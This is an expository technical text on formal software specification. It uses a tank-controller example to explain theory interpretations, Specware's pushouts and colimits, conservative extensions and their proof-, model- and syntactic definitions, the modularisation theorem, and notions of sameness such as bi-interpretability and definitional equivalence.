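The tank would need a quotient if the old model had one moment per minute and the new one had one per second. Sixty new moments would then correspond to one old moment, and the definition of temp could not depend on which of them is chosen. It could be the highest reading in the minute, for example. Suppose the engineers also count valve A as open in a minute if it is open at any second of that minute, and do the same for B. The translation of W then requires that A and B never both open within the same minute, even at different seconds. A controller that shuts A and opens B halfway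 through a minute violates this, although the valves are never open together. The obligation for W fails, and the engineers learn that their definition of "open" is too coarse.

### Merging the valves

When a single valve V replaces A and B, it is easy to define the new symbol from the old ones:

V(t) ↔ A(t) ∨ B(t)

But this translates the new vocabulary into the old, and the engineers need the opposite. To carry over W and φ, they must find counterparts for sentences about A and B in a vocabulary with only temp and V.

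For φ they can. It mentions the valves only in the combination "A or B", so with the definition above it is equivalent to

∀t (temp(t) > 100 → V(t)).

W, "never both open", has no such counterpart, as one can prove with a method that Alessandro Padoa presented in Paris in 1900. *Tarski on Padoa's method* (Hodges 2007) describes it as a way to show that one symbol of a theory is not definable from the others. The proof gives two models of the theory that differ only in the meaning of that symbol. A definition would use only the symbols whose meanings the models share, so it would give the same meaning in both. Since the meanings differ, there is no such definition.

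The same reasoning applies to sentences. Take two structures with a single moment each:

| | temp | V | A | B | φ | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valve open | 110 | open | open | shut | true | true |
| Both valves open | 110 | open | open | open | true | false |

Both structures satisfy φ and the definition of V. They agree on temp and V, so any sentence using only those terms has the same truth value in both. W is true in only one of them, so it is not equivalent to any such sentence. This argument requires that W not be an axiom, since W must be false in one of the structures. Even if W is an axiom, A is not definable from temp and V. A structure with only A open and one with only B open both satisfy W and φ and agree on temp and V, but they differ on A.

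Padoa also claimed the converse, that such a pair of models exists whenever a symbol is undefinable. Hodges gives a counterexample in second-order arithmetic, where axioms can quantify over sets of numbers. There are only countably many definitions, so some set of numbers X has none. The counterexample adds a predicate R and, for each number n, an axiom stating that R holds of n if n is in X, or that it doesn't if n is not. These axioms fix R completely, so no two models can differ on R alone, yet R has no definition. The converse does hold for first-order logic, and nLab's *Beth definability theorem* credits the first proof to Evert Beth in 1953. Specware's language is higher-order, so failing to find two such models doesn't show that a definition exists.

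The engineers can still stipulate counterparts for A and B, for example by defining A as V and B as a valve that never opens. The translation of φ is then equivalent to the sentence about V above, the translation of W is trivially true, and every obligation holds. This is reasonable if the redesign removed B and enlarged A, though it makes a choice that the old specification left to the controller. It is better than mapping both symbols to V, which produced the false theorem that the tank never overheats.

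A trivially true W, however, does not serve whatever purpose the old rule had. If, for example, the rule existed because two open valves drained the tank too fast, the new design needs a limit on how far V may open. The engineers have to write that axiom themselves, because it could not be expressed in the old vocabulary.

### Redefining "open"

The third change, from *commanded open* to *measured more than 90% open*, leaves every symbol in place. If A and B are primitive symbols in the old specification, the obvious translation maps each to itself, which leaves W and φ unchanged and makes every obligation trivial. The check does not detect the change because nothing in the old theory recorded what "open" meant.

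The result is different if the old specification had a predicate cmdA for "the controller has commanded valve A to open" and defined A by it:

A(t) ↔ cmdA(t)

Suppose the new specification keeps cmdA, adds a sensor reading posA in percent, and defines A(t) as posA(t) > 90. The old definition then gives rise to a definition obligation:

∀t (posA(t) > 90 ↔ cmdA(t))

The new theory doesn't prove this, because it allows for valves that stick or jam. The failed obligation is exactly the assumption the engineers would need to treat the two meanings as one.

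Leaving A out of the translation doesn't hide the change either, at least in IMPS, which then goes by the old definition and not by the shared name. Unless the new theory has a symbol with the same definition, A goes to cmdA, B likewise goes to cmdB, and φ becomes

∀t (temp(t) > 100 → cmdA(t) ∨ cmdB(t)).

This doesn't follow from a φ′ about measured positions, since a valve that happens to be jammed open satisfies φ′ without any command.

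It seems better to keep both predicates and decide, for each old sentence, which one it was about. The engineers could instead make the obligation provable by adding an axiom that the valves always follow their commands, but the new world model would then assume what the sensors were installed to check.

### Composing one revision with the next

Specifications change more than once. Suppose the split tank had Celsius thermometers, and the engineers later install Fahrenheit ones. The second revision has a mediator of its own, with the definitions

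top(t) = (topF(t) − 32) × 5/9

bot(t) = (botF(t) − 32) × 5/9.

To carry the original specification to the newest one, Specware glues the two mediators together along the intermediate specification that both contain. The result has temp, top, bot, topF and botF, with all three definitions, and it serves as the mediator for the whole journey. Substituting one definition into the other gives the translation of φ:

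∀t (topF(t) > 212 ∨ botF(t) > 212 → A(t) ∨ B(t))

Srinivas and Jüllig rely on two facts to show that the composite is again an interpretation. A definitional extension of a definitional extension is itself a definitional extension, and gluing preserves definitional extensions. So the engineers needn't repeat the proofs for the first revision and only have to meet the obligations of the second.

The gluing operation is a *pushout*, a construction from category theory. It starts from two theory morphisms out of a common specification, pools the symbols of all three specifications, treats any two symbols as the same if a morphism sends one to the other, and collects the translated axioms. Smith (2006), in *Composition by Colimit and Formal Software Development*, reports that a program can do this in nearly linear time. His example combines a theory of reflexive and transitive relations with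 a theory of antisymmetric relations, both built on a bare theory with a sort E and a relation le. The three copies of E become one sort and the three copies of le become one relation, so the result is the theory of partial orders, with three axioms about that relation. Smith describes it as the simplest specification that combines the two, because it has exactly one suitable morphism to any other specification that refines both.

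### Assembling a specification from parts

A *colimit* extends the pushout to any number of specifications connected by any pattern of morphisms. One can use it to build a large specification from small parts, including several differently named copies of the same part.

The result of combining specifications depends on what they share. In *Ontology Reuse and Application*, Uschold, Healy and colleagues (1998) needed both addition and multiplication of physical quantities. They took two copies of a specification for a commutative operation, renamed the operation "plus" in one and "times" in the other, and declared that the copies shared only the sort for quantities. The combined specification, the colimit, then had one sort, two operations and two commutativity axioms.

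The tank's valves could come from a single specification with a sort for times and a predicate "open", used once for A and once for B. If the copies share only the sort for times, the colimit has two valves with the same times, as intended. If they share nothing, each valve has its own times, and W cannot be stated because it refers to both valves at the same moment. If they share "open" as well, A and B become one symbol, as they did in the search-and-replace merger. A colimit also combines axioms without checking them against one another, so parts that are consistent separately can be inconsistent together.

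Interpretations of the parts can also be combined if they agree where the parts overlap. If one team translates times as seconds in the valve specification and another as minutes in the temperature specification, the two translations can't be combined. Srinivas and Jüllig found agreement hard to check in general, partly because it is hard to tell whether two interpretations are equal. In Specware, the user therefore supplies explicit arrows that show how one interpretation is part of another, and the system compares the resulting morphisms symbol by symbol.

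Srinivas and Jüllig's largest example is topological sorting, the problem of listing partially ordered items in a sequence that respects the order. They translate total orders into sequences, and partial orders into pairs of sequences, one for the elements and one for the ordering relation. They translate the partial orders in stages, first into graphs, then into sets of nodes and edges, and finally into sequences. An extra arrow records that both translations are about the same elements. They show that assembling the parts at every stage and then composing the stages gives the same interpretation as composing the stages for each part and assembling at the end.

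### Specware in industry

According to Smith's slides, a finished chain of interpretations should guarantee that the program terminates on all legal inputs and has the properties in the original specification. This holds if people or provers discharge the obligations for every specification and morphism, and the last step to program code preserves the definitions. He lists the code generators, the compilers and the underlying machine as remaining concerns.

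Most of the documented industrial use is at Boeing. Uschold and colleagues started from a program that decides where to drill weight-saving holes in aircraft panels. The program treated every physical quantity as a plain number, so it could not convert units or detect when feet were added to pounds. To fix this, they translated an existing formal vocabulary of engineering mathematics into Specware's language. Turning classes into sorts and functions into operators was harder than it first looked, because the two languages had different semantics and different habits of expression. The team never settled whether classes and subclasses corresponded exactly to sorts and subsorts. They concluded that the work was far from automatic but judged, subjectively, that it was quicker than designing the vocabulary from scratch.

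A larger Boeing program placed electrical equipment on an airliner's shelves. In *Industrial application*, an announcement to fellow category theorists, Healy (1999) called it applied research that was not yet in technology transfer. Williamson (2001) adds in *Systems Synthesis* that people often did the proofs by hand. In 1999 the Boeing team changed several specifications and replayed the derivation to get a new program. When a replay fails, Specware can identify which earlier design steps need rework, as long as its theorem prover is adequate.

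Accounts of how Motorola used Specware conflict. Pavlovic and Smith, who worked at Kestrel, report that Specware generated and certified the secure operating-system kernel of a cryptographic chip released in 1998. According to Williamson, Motorola wrote the requirements and part of the design of a secure kernel in Specware, and the work led to a product, but Specware generated no software.

Williamson also describes the only controlled comparison among these cases, which the US National Security Agency sponsored. Two aerospace contractors each built a card-key entry system from the same informal requirements. One used Specware, and the other used a conventional process rated at level 4 of the Capability Maturity Model, a scale for how well a company manages its software development. The Specware team took four months and the other team two. The Specware system's decisions about whom to admit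 were right 77% of the time, compared with 56% for the conventional system. Much of the Specware system's error came from an ambiguous requirement that its team had misread. The evaluators judged that one simple change to an abstract specification would raise its figure to 98%, while the conventional system could gain only a few points without costly rework. They found Specware far better but not mature enough for wide use.

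Each side had only one team, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from differences between the teams. The method also can't catch errors like the misread requirement, which arose when someone translated the English into the first formal specification, before there was any theory for a morphism to start from.

Specware is still free to download from GitHub. Kestrel Institute's *What is Specware?* lists a small operating system and a family of concurrent garbage collectors among its applications. It can produce Common Lisp, C, Java or Haskell, and it passes proof obligations to the prover Isabelle/HOL. Development seems to have slowed long ago. Kestrel Institute's *Release Notes* give the current release as 4.2.13, which works with the 2011 version of Isabelle. The README for the GitHub version dates from January 2016.

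## How does a conservative extension show that nothing was added?

The search-and-replace merger of valves A and B met every proof obligation, yet the merged theory implies that the tank never gets hotter than 100. Proof obligations can't catch this, because they only check that old theorems survive. To rule out additions, engineers need the converse. A theory morphism σ is *conservative* if, for every old sentence s,

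if the new theory proves σ(s), then the old theory proves s.

Logicians usually define conservativity for extensions, which keep all the old symbols and axioms and add more, so σ(s) is s. Rabe points out in *A Logical Framework Perspective on Conservativity* that the definition is both simpler and more general if σ can be any morphism. A revised specification rarely contains the old one word for word, so engineers need the general version.

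A conservative interpretation is a *faithful interpretation*. Under it, an old sentence is a theorem exactly when its translation is. Jeřábek (2017), in *Recursive functions and existentially closed structures*, has a separate word, *cointerpretation*, for a translation that adds nothing but may lose something. Suppose the engineers rename the tank's symbols and forget to copy the axioms. The new theory then proves only truths of logic and arithmetic, so it adds nothing about the tank, but W and φ are gone. (Terms vary. What Rodrigues and colleagues call an interpretation is already faithful, and they call the one-way version a semi-interpretation.)

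Conservativity also preserves consistency. An inconsistent theory proves the translation of every old sentence, including contradictions, so it can't be conservative over a consistent theory. The merged tank with the entry from the maintenance log met all its obligations because it was inconsistent, so it fails the conservativity test.

### Witnesses

One sentence is enough to show that a morphism is not conservative. A *witness* is an old sentence whose translation the new theory proves although the old theory does not prove the sentence. For the search-and-replace merger, which sends both A and B to V, the sentence

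∀t temp(t) ≤ 100

is a witness. It doesn't mention the valves, so σ leaves it as it is. The new theory proves it, because V is never open and yet has to be open above 100, while the old theory has a model that reaches 110. The evidence consists of a two-line proof in the new theory and one small model of the old. Anybody can check both without knowing how the engineers found them.

Other sentences also show that merging A and B into V is not conservative. "A is never open" becomes "V is never open", which is an axiom of the new theory. "A is open exactly when B is" becomes "V is open exactly when V is", which is provable by logic alone, whatever axioms the new theory has. So a translation that sends two predicates to one is conservative only if the old theory already proves them equivalent.

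Sensible mergers also have witnesses. The engineers could define A as V, and B as a valve that never opens. The temperature can then rise without limit, but "B is never open" is a witness, because its translation is trivially true and the old theory allowed B to open. The engineers can accept this sentence because removing B was the point of the redesign, whereas nobody decided that the liquid should never exceed 100.

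A witness is therefore not always evidence of a mistake. *Rôle of conservative extension* (1997), a design note by the Common Framework Initiative, which designed CASL, explains that calling an extension conservative states an intention to protect the part being extended and creates a proof obligation. The note advises against the label when the extension is a refinement, which is meant to narrow what the old part allowed. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025) similarly reports that maintainers of ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for a field of knowledge, use conservative extensions to add statements about new symbols while preserving how the original ones behave.

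The engineers can also require conservativity for only part of the old vocabulary. After removing B, they might require it only for sentences that mention the temperature and no valve. This requirement is met because any temperature record is compatible with a valve V that opens exactly when the temperature is above 100.

The result also depends on which axioms are compared. Suppose someone moves φ out of the safety specification and into the world model W′, as though it were a fact about the environment. W′ and φ′ together have the same theorems as before, so a check on the whole specification passes, but the verifier can now assume what it was supposed to prove. Checking W′ separately against W reveals the problem, with φ as the witness.

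### Three definitions

Rabe compares three definitions of conservativity for a morphism σ from an old theory to a new one:

- σ is *proof-theoretically conservative* if an old sentence is provable exactly when its translation is. This is the definition used so far.
- σ is *model-theoretically conservative* if every model of the old theory is the reduct of some model of the new one.
- σ is *syntactically conservative* if it has a *retraction*, a theory morphism from the new theory back to the old that undoes σ.

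The merged valve fails all three. For instance, A and B are open at the same times in any reduct of a merged tank, so an old model in which only B is open is not a reduct of any merged tank.

Syntactic conservativity implies the model-theoretic kind. Let r be the retraction and M a model of the old theory. Since r is a theory morphism from the new theory to the old, the reduct of M along r is a model of the new theory. The reduct of that model along σ gives each old symbol the meaning that r(σ(symbol)) has in M. Because r undoes σ, this is the symbol's original meaning in M, so the second reduct is M itself.

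Model-theoretic conservativity implies proof-theoretic conservativity, at least in a logic such as first-order logic, where a theory proves exactly the sentences true in all its models. Suppose the old theory does not prove s. Then s is false in some model M of the old theory, and by model-theoretic conservativity M is the reduct of some model M′ of the new theory. By the satisfaction condition, σ(s) is false in M′, so the new theory does not prove σ(s).

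A retraction r also shows directly that the extension is conservative in the proof-theoretic sense. Applying r to every line of a proof of σ(s) in the new theory gives a proof of r(σ(s)) in the old theory, and r(σ(s)) is provably equivalent to s. An engineer who distrusts the new axioms can therefore convert any proof of a statement in the old vocabulary into one that doesn't use them.

Rabe connects these definitions with an older distinction between rules of inference. A rule is *derivable* if one can build it from the existing rules. For example, the rule that infers H from F, G and F → (G → H) is modus ponens used twice. A rule is *admissible* if adding it makes no new sentence provable, even if one cannot build it from the others. In proof systems that consist mostly of axioms, the rule "if F leads to G, infer F → G" is admissible but not derivable, and proving that it is admissible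 takes an induction over all possible proofs. A retraction corresponds to a derivation, and proof-theoretic conservativity to admissibility. If someone later adds another rule, a derivation still works, but the induction has a new case and may fail.

The model-theoretic definition is between the other two in strength, and its exact strength depends on what counts as a model. Rabe notes that in classical logic, model-theoretic and proof-theoretic conservativity would coincide if a model were only a complete, consistent list of true sentences. But ordinary models contain more information. Two structures can make exactly the same sentences true and still differ, and an extension can be compatible with only one of them.

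### A number line with no room for addition

Paulo Veloso published an example of this in 1992, which Hutter (1999), in *What is the problem?*, retells. The old theory describes the natural numbers using only zero, the successor function s (which takes each number to the next) and the order <. It has six axioms:

- every number is 0 or a successor;
- x < s(y) exactly when x < y or x = y;
- nothing is less than 0;
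- for any x and y, either x < y, x = y or y < x;
- if x < y, then y is not less than x;
- if x < y and y < z, then x < z.

(The printed version of the second axiom has only "if … then". That would allow a model with a single number, 0, that is its own successor, so the example needs "exactly when".)

This theory is *complete*, meaning that for every sentence in its vocabulary, it proves the sentence or its negation. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with a computable list of axioms can do this for arithmetic with addition and multiplication, but his argument does not apply here because zero, successor and order cannot express enough arithmetic.

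The new theory adds a symbol + and three axioms:

∀x 0 + x = x

∀x ∀y s(y) + x = s(y + x)

∀x ∀y x < s(y) + x

The first two form the usual recursive definition of addition. The third would follow from them by induction, but the theory has no induction axiom.

The extension is proof-theoretically conservative. The ordinary natural numbers with ordinary addition satisfy all nine axioms, so the new theory is consistent. If the new theory proved a sentence in the old language that the old theory does not prove, then the old theory, being complete, would prove the negation of that sentence. The new theory would prove the negation too, and would therefore be inconsistent. The same reasoning shows that any interpretation of a complete theory in a consistent one is faithful.

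The extension is not model-theoretically conservative. The six old axioms have models other than the natural numbers. In one of them, a second row of numbers comes after 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. This row has no beginning and no end, like the integers, and everything in it is greater than every ordinary number. No operation + on this structure satisfies the three new axioms:

1. Take any number a in the second row. It is a successor, so the third axiom gives a + a > a.
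2. Everything greater than a lies a finite number of steps further along the same row. So a + a is n steps after a, for some n of at least 1. Write this as a + a = sⁿ(a).
3. Let b be the number n steps before a, so that a = sⁿ(b). The row has no beginning, so b is in it too.
4. Applying the second axiom n times gives a + a = sⁿ(b) + a = sⁿ(b + a).
5. So sⁿ(b + a) = sⁿ(a). Going back n steps from both sides leaves b + a = a.
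6. But b is also a successor, so the third axiom gives b + a > a, a contradiction.

Adding an infinitely large number to itself must give a number that is infinitely larger still, which would need a third row. No sentence about zero, successor and order can express this requirement, because every such sentence has the same truth value in the two-row structure as in the natural numbers. Hutter therefore attributes the difference between the two definitions to the weakness of the logic.

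Second-order logic, which is stronger, closes the gap in this case because it can quantify over operations. It can therefore express that some operation satisfies the three axioms for + in a sentence that uses only the old symbols. This sentence follows from the new theory and is false in the two-row structure, so it is a witness, which first-order logic cannot express.

### Translating back

We can show that a translation lost nothing by discharging a finite list of proof obligations, one for each old axiom and a few more for sorts and constants, but in general there is no such list for showing that it added nothing. The most important added consequence in the merged tank specification, that the temperature never exceeds 100, was not an axiom of either theory, so checking the axioms one at a time would not have found it. A retraction provides a finite list again because it is itself a theory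 morphism, with ordinary proof obligations.

For the split tank, the new theory has the axioms W, φ′ (if either end is above 100, a valve is open) and the axiom that the bottom is never hotter than the top. The mediator adds the definition of temp as the larger of top and bot. To go back, let r send both top and bot to temp, and leave temp, A, B, the times and the numbers alone. The engineers then have four sentences to prove in the old theory:

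| Sentence in the mediator | Its translation under r | Proof in the old theory |
|---|---|---|
| W | W | An axiom |
| max(top(t), bot(t)) > 100 → A(t) ∨ B(t) | max(temp(t), temp(t)) > 100 → A(t) ∨ B(t) | Equivalent to φ |
| bot(t) ≤ top(t) | temp(t) ≤ temp(t) | Arithmetic |
| temp(t) = max(top(t), bot(t)) | temp(t) = max(temp(t), temp(t)) | Arithmetic |

They must also check that r undoes the original translation. That translation sends temp to max(top, bot), and r sends this to max(temp, temp), which equals temp. So the split adds no new theorems in the old vocabulary. In terms of models, r turns each model of the old tank into a model of the new one in which the top and bottom are always equally hot.

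By the *Model Conservative Verification Theorem* in IMPS, an extension of a theory is model-theoretically conservative if some interpretation of the extension in the original theory fixes the original, meaning that it sends each original expression to itself. The theorem applies to the split tank because the mediator proves the old axioms, and so extends the old theory, and r fixes temp, A and B. IMPS can therefore check that the mediator adds nothing with the same machinery it uses to check that nothing was lost, applied to an interpretation in the opposite direction.

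Farmer's *A General Method for Safely Overwriting Theories in Mechanized Mathematics Systems* (1994) proves the theorem for first-order logic with several sorts, using the argument from reducts. Mathematical software often replaces a theory with an extended version, so every reference to the old theory becomes a reference to the new one. If the extension adds a bad axiom, everything that relied on the old theory inherits it. The same risk arises when a team replaces a specification that other people's proofs depend on.

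The interpretation back into the old theory can be very simple. One of Farmer's examples adds a new function f with the axiom f(f(x)) = f(x). Interpreting f as the identity function satisfies this axiom. Another example adds vectors to the theory of fields and interprets them as elements of the field, since a field is a one-dimensional vector space over itself. The interpretation only has to show that the new axioms put no further constraints on the old symbols, so it doesn't have to cover every possible f or every vector space.

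A proposed retraction may fail because the new theory adds something. Suppose the engineers include the axiom that top never exceeds 150. Under r, this becomes "temp never exceeds 150", which the old theory does not prove. Since the bottom is never hotter than the top, the new theory limits both ends to 150, so "temp never exceeds 150" is a witness. No other retraction can succeed, because a retraction would rule out every witness.

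But suppose they drop the axiom that the bottom is never hotter than the top. The retraction r still fails for the same reason, although the new theory no longer adds anything about temp. A different retraction, which sends bot to temp and top to the smaller of temp and 150, shows that nothing was added. The axiom about top then holds trivially, and the larger of the two expressions is always temp. A failed retraction is therefore a reason to try another one or look for a witness, but it does not by itself prove that the new theory adds something.

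An extension can be model-theoretically conservative without having a retraction that the logic can express, though a richer notion of translation may supply one. Farmer starts with two sorts and adds a third for pairs, with operations that form a pair and take it apart. Any model of the original theory expands to include pairs, but his first-order logic has no interpretation of the extended theory in the original, because neither original sort can stand in for the sort of pairs. In simple type theory, which has sorts of functions, he can interpret a pair as a suitable function. The more general translations that Jeřábek describes would also work, because they can represent one object by several.

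Without a retraction, one can still describe how to expand each model. *Weak essentially undecidable theories of hereditarily finite multisets* (2026) does this for a theory of multisets, collections in which repetitions count. The extension adds a containment relation ⊑ and a single axiom, which states that x ⊑ t holds exactly when x is t itself or t has some member u with x ⊑ u. Because ⊑ appears on both sides, the axiom is not an explicit definition. But in any model of the original axioms, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees a smallest relation that satisfies the new axiom, and this relation can serve as the meaning of ⊑. Every model therefore expands, so the new axiom adds no consequences for the old symbols.

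### Reusing a check when specifications combine

Suppose a library contains an alarm component. It starts from a bare specification with a sort for times and a predicate hot, and adds a predicate alarm with one axiom:

∀t (hot(t) → alarm(t))

The component is conservative over the bare specification, with a retraction that sends alarm to hot. To use it, the engineers define hot in the tank theory as temp(t) > 100, then form the pushout, which joins the alarm component to the tank theory along their common part. The combined theory has the tank's axioms and a rule that the alarm sounds whenever the temperature is above 100. If this kind of pushout always preserves conservativity, the library's authors need to prove it only once.

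A retraction from the component to the bare specification always gives a retraction from the combined theory to the tank. The new retraction leaves the tank's symbols unchanged and maps each of the component's symbols back to the bare specification and then into the tank. Here, alarm maps to hot, which means temp(t) > 100 in the tank. Rabe proves the general result for a logical framework that can represent many logics.

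Instantiation also preserves model-theoretic conservativity, a result Farmer calls the *Model Conservative Instantiation Theorem*. Any model of the tank theory can be read back as a model of the bare specification. Since the component is conservative, this model can be expanded to include an alarm. Giving alarm the same meaning in the tank model then produces a model of the combined theory.

Proof-theoretic conservativity does not survive in every logic. An example from Popescu, Şerbănuţă and Roşu, in *A Semantic Approach to Interpolation*, shows how it can break down. Consider a logic whose only sentences are equations that hold for all x. The old theory has two functions, d₁ and d₂, and no axioms. An extension adds a function c and two equations:

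d₂(x) = c(d₁(x))

d₁(d₂(x)) = c(d₂(x))

The only equations about d₁ and d₂ alone that follow from these are trivial ones, such as d₁(x) = d₁(x). So in this logic the extension is proof-theoretically conservative. Now merge d₁ and d₂ into a single function d, about which there are no axioms, and glue the extension on. Its equations become d(x) = c(d(x)) and d(d(x)) = c(d(x)), and together they imply

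d(d(x)) = d(x).

This is a new claim about d. The extension passed the check before the merger, and the same extension fails it afterwards.

In full first-order logic, the extension would not have been conservative from the start, because it implies the sentence "if d₁ and d₂ agree everywhere, then d₁(d₁(x)) = d₁(x) for every x". That sentence uses only the old vocabulary and is not a theorem of a theory without axioms. Equational logic has no "if", so it can't state this sentence, and the failure appears only once a merger makes d₁ and d₂ agree everywhere.

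The sentence with "if" is an *interpolant*. By Craig's interpolation theorem, whenever one first-order sentence implies another, there is a sentence in their shared vocabulary that is implied by the first and implies the second. For first-order logic with several sorts, this is enough to prove the *modularisation theorem*: if a theory is a conservative extension of another, gluing it to a third theory along an interpretation gives a conservative extension of the third theory. *On the Modularization Theorem for logical specifications* (Veloso and Maibaum, 1995) proves the theorem and describes it as a basic tool for preserving a specification's modular structure under refinement.

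Poubel and Veloso's *Sobre o Teorema da Modularização* gives a proof that we can follow using the tank example. Suppose the combined theory proves some sentence ψ that is about the tank and does not contain alarm.

1. The axioms behind this proof come partly from the tank theory and partly from the alarm component. By a version of Craig's theorem, there are sentences in the vocabulary the two share, which is just the times and hot, that follow from the alarm component and that, with the tank's axioms, imply ψ.
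2. The alarm component is conservative over the bare specification. So the bare specification already proves these sentences.
3. Interpretations preserve theorems, so the tank theory proves them too.
4. The tank theory therefore proves ψ without the alarm.

The second step needs more care if the interpretation merges symbols, as with d₁ and d₂, because the proof may rely on the merger. Poubel and Veloso first merge the same symbols in both the bare specification and its extension, which amounts to adding a set K of sentences that equate them. If the extension together with K proves a sentence β, then the extension alone proves "if K, then β". This sentence uses only the old symbols, so by conservativity the bare specification proves it too. Hence the extension remains conservative after the merger. The argument depends on being able to write "if K, then β", which the logic of equations does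 not allow.

The engineers could not avoid the problem by assuming that interpretations are faithful, because putting a component to use generally adds detail. For example, the tank theory interprets the bare predicate *hot* and adds facts about it. Only the extension has to be conservative, not the interpretation along which the engineers glue it.

The theorem also allows development in stages. One team might implement A in B by interpreting A in a conservative extension of B, while another implements B in C the same way. Combining the two steps means gluing their mediators, and the result must again be a conservative extension. Poubel and Veloso stress that the theorem lets a tool compose the steps with no extra effort from the programmer. The theorem also applies to parameterized specifications. When a specification of stacks of arbitrary data becomes one of stacks of natural numbers,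 the theorem guarantees that the stacks add nothing to the theory of the numbers.

The result itself, not just this proof, depends on interpolation. Dimitrakos and Maibaum (2000), in *On a generalized modularization theorem*, showed in a general logical setting that a given pushout preserves faithful morphisms exactly when the logic has the corresponding interpolants. *A Proof Theory for Profinite Modal Algebras* (2025) gives a counterpart for modal logics, in which Craig's theorem holds if and only if pushouts of certain algebras preserve injective maps, the algebraic form of conservative extensions.

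*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) presents a consequence of Craig's theorem for knowledge bases that is also useful to teams combining specifications. If two first-order theories are consistent separately but contradict each other when combined, one of them proves a sentence in their shared vocabulary that the other refutes. The teams can read that sentence and decide who is right.

Interpolation can fail when both teams merge sorts. In an example adapted from Popescu and colleagues, an old specification has one sort for temperature settings and another for pressure settings. Its only other symbols are two constants, one in each sort, for the settings that trigger the alarms. One team puts all settings into a single sort and requires the two alarm settings to differ. Another team also uses a single sort, but has one constant for both alarms. Each team's specification is consistent,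 but together they imply that a setting differs from itself. No sentence in the old vocabulary can express this conflict, because that vocabulary cannot compare a temperature setting with a pressure setting. Popescu and colleagues show that interpolants exist if at least one of the two translations keeps different sorts apart. This condition always holds in the modularisation theorem, because an extension leaves the old sorts unchanged.

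### Which definition should a check use?

CoFI's *What are the consequences for CASL?* (1999), the second part of the note Hutter wrote for the design of CASL, takes up this question. Hutter had expected the proof-theoretic definition to suit provers better, but came to prefer the model-theoretic one while writing. The model-theoretic definition does not depend on the logic, which matters for CASL because its tools translate specifications into several logics. The proof-theoretic definition concerns infinitely many sentences and cannot be reduced to a simple condition on the axioms, so adopting it would not have made checks easier. But Hutter knew no uniform way of proving model-theoretic conservativity either, and compared the change of mind to "curing one evil with an even worse evil", though people already knew how to prove it for some kinds of extension, such as functions defined by approved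 forms of recursion.

Farmer also chose the model-theoretic definition. It is strong enough to be safe, because extensions that meet it preserve both models and theorems, and weak enough to be practical, because nearly all the systems that restricted overwriting already allowed only such extensions. He mentions one exception, the Boyer–Moore prover, which lets users add record-like data types that are proof-theoretically but not model-theoretically conservative.

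For a first-order specification like the tank's, the proof-theoretic definition still seems the better standard. It requires that no further statement in the old vocabulary become provable, which is what "no more" was supposed to mean. When an extension fails this test, engineers can always read a newly provable sentence and accept or reject it. The usual objection is that gluing specifications together can destroy conservativeness, but the modularisation theorem rules this out for first-order extensions. The model-theoretic definition would reject Veloso's addition axioms because they rule out a number line with a second, infinitely distant row, even though losing that model would not matter if the numbers represented the ticks of a controller's clock.

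The case for the model-theoretic definition is stronger when the logic is weak, or when someone plans to move the specification to a more expressive logic. In equational logic, this definition would have ruled out the function c before the merger, because a model has no expansion if d₁ and d₂ are the same function in it and applying that function twice differs from applying it once. A team that moves from first-order to second-order logic may find that an extension it had accepted now has a witness.

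Engineers can often avoid choosing among the three senses of conservativity. A retraction establishes conservativity in all three senses and a witness refutes it in all three, so it makes sense to look for both, though no morphism has both. For an extension like Veloso's, neither exists, and a team could never learn this from the search alone.

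## Can two specifications be shown to say exactly the same thing?

An extension can be conservative and still add requirements. In the tank example, the engineers split the temperature into top and bot and defined temp as the larger of the two. Suppose they also require top and bot to differ by less than 20 at all times. The extension is conservative because every model of the old theory expands to a model of the new one if top and bot are both set equal to temp. But the new specification rules out a tank at 80 on top and 50 at the bottom with both valves shut, which the old one allowed.

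Conservativity concerns only sentences in the old vocabulary, and none of these can compare the two ends of the tank. To detect the new requirement, the engineers need a comparison that also covers the new vocabulary. Logicians have several definitions of when two theories are the same, so it is natural to try those first.

### Three definitions of sameness

Each definition starts with an interpretation of each theory in the other. The definitions differ in what they require of a translation from the first theory to the second and back.

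*Mutual interpretability* is the weakest and puts no condition on the round trip. It guarantees little more than that if either theory is consistent, so is the other. For instance, the old tank theory allows the tank to overheat, but it is mutually interpretable with a stricter theory that rules this out by adding the axiom "the temperature never exceeds 100". Leaving every symbol unchanged interprets the old theory in the stricter one. Mapping temp to the smaller of temp and 100 interprets the stricter theory in the old one, since it makes both the extra axiom and φ trivially true.

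*Bi-interpretability* also requires each round trip to lead back to a copy of the starting point, with a formula that matches the original to the copy. The natural numbers and the integers are an example. The natural numbers are the non-negative integers, and one can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers, with (a, b) standing for a − b. A round trip from the natural numbers turns 3 into the class of pairs (3, 0), (4, 1), (5, 2) and so on. The rule "n corresponds to the class of (n, 0)" matches the natural numbers exactly to their copy. Matching structures make the same sentences true, so every sentence is provably equivalent to its round-trip translation, which makes both interpretations faithful. *When Bi-Interpretability Implies Synonymy* (Friedman and Visser, 2025) adds that bi-interpretability preserves the symmetries of a theory's models and whether a finite list of axioms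 is enough for the theory.

*Definitional equivalence*, which Friedman and Visser call synonymy, is the strictest of these notions. Each round trip must return exactly the structure it started from. Suppose the tank's single thermometer changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The engineers translate temp as (tempF − 32) × 5/9 and, in the other direction, tempF as temp × 9/5 + 32. Substituting either expression into the other gives back the original symbol. Equivalently, the two theories have a common definitional extension, which here is a specification containing both readings, each definable from the other. Such theories have the same content in different notation. A retraction is half of a definitional equivalence, since it only guarantees the round trip that starts from the old theory.

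### When the two strictest definitions differ

It is hard to find natural theories that are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent. *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-Interpretability Apart* (Chen and Meadows, 2025) begins with a toy pair, T and S. The axioms of T require only that there are infinitely many objects. S has the same axioms and also a name, c, for one of the objects, but no axioms about c.

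Removing the object named c from a model of S gives a model of T. Going back requires an extra object, which can be built from triples. A triple (x, y, y) stands for x, and all triples whose last two entries differ count as a single new object, named c. Each round trip gives a copy of the original model, so the theories are bi-interpretable. They are not definitionally equivalent, because that would require keeping the same objects and using a formula of T to pick out one of them as c. T has no vocabulary that distinguishes one object from another, so no formula can do this.

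Chen and Meadows also treat a pair of theories that mathematicians use. One is second-order arithmetic, which is about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The other is a version of set theory in which every set is countable. The two are known to be bi-interpretable. Arithmetic can represent a countable set by a relation on numbers that mirrors the set's structure of members, members of members and so on. Many relations represent the same set, so the interpretation has to treat those relations as equal.

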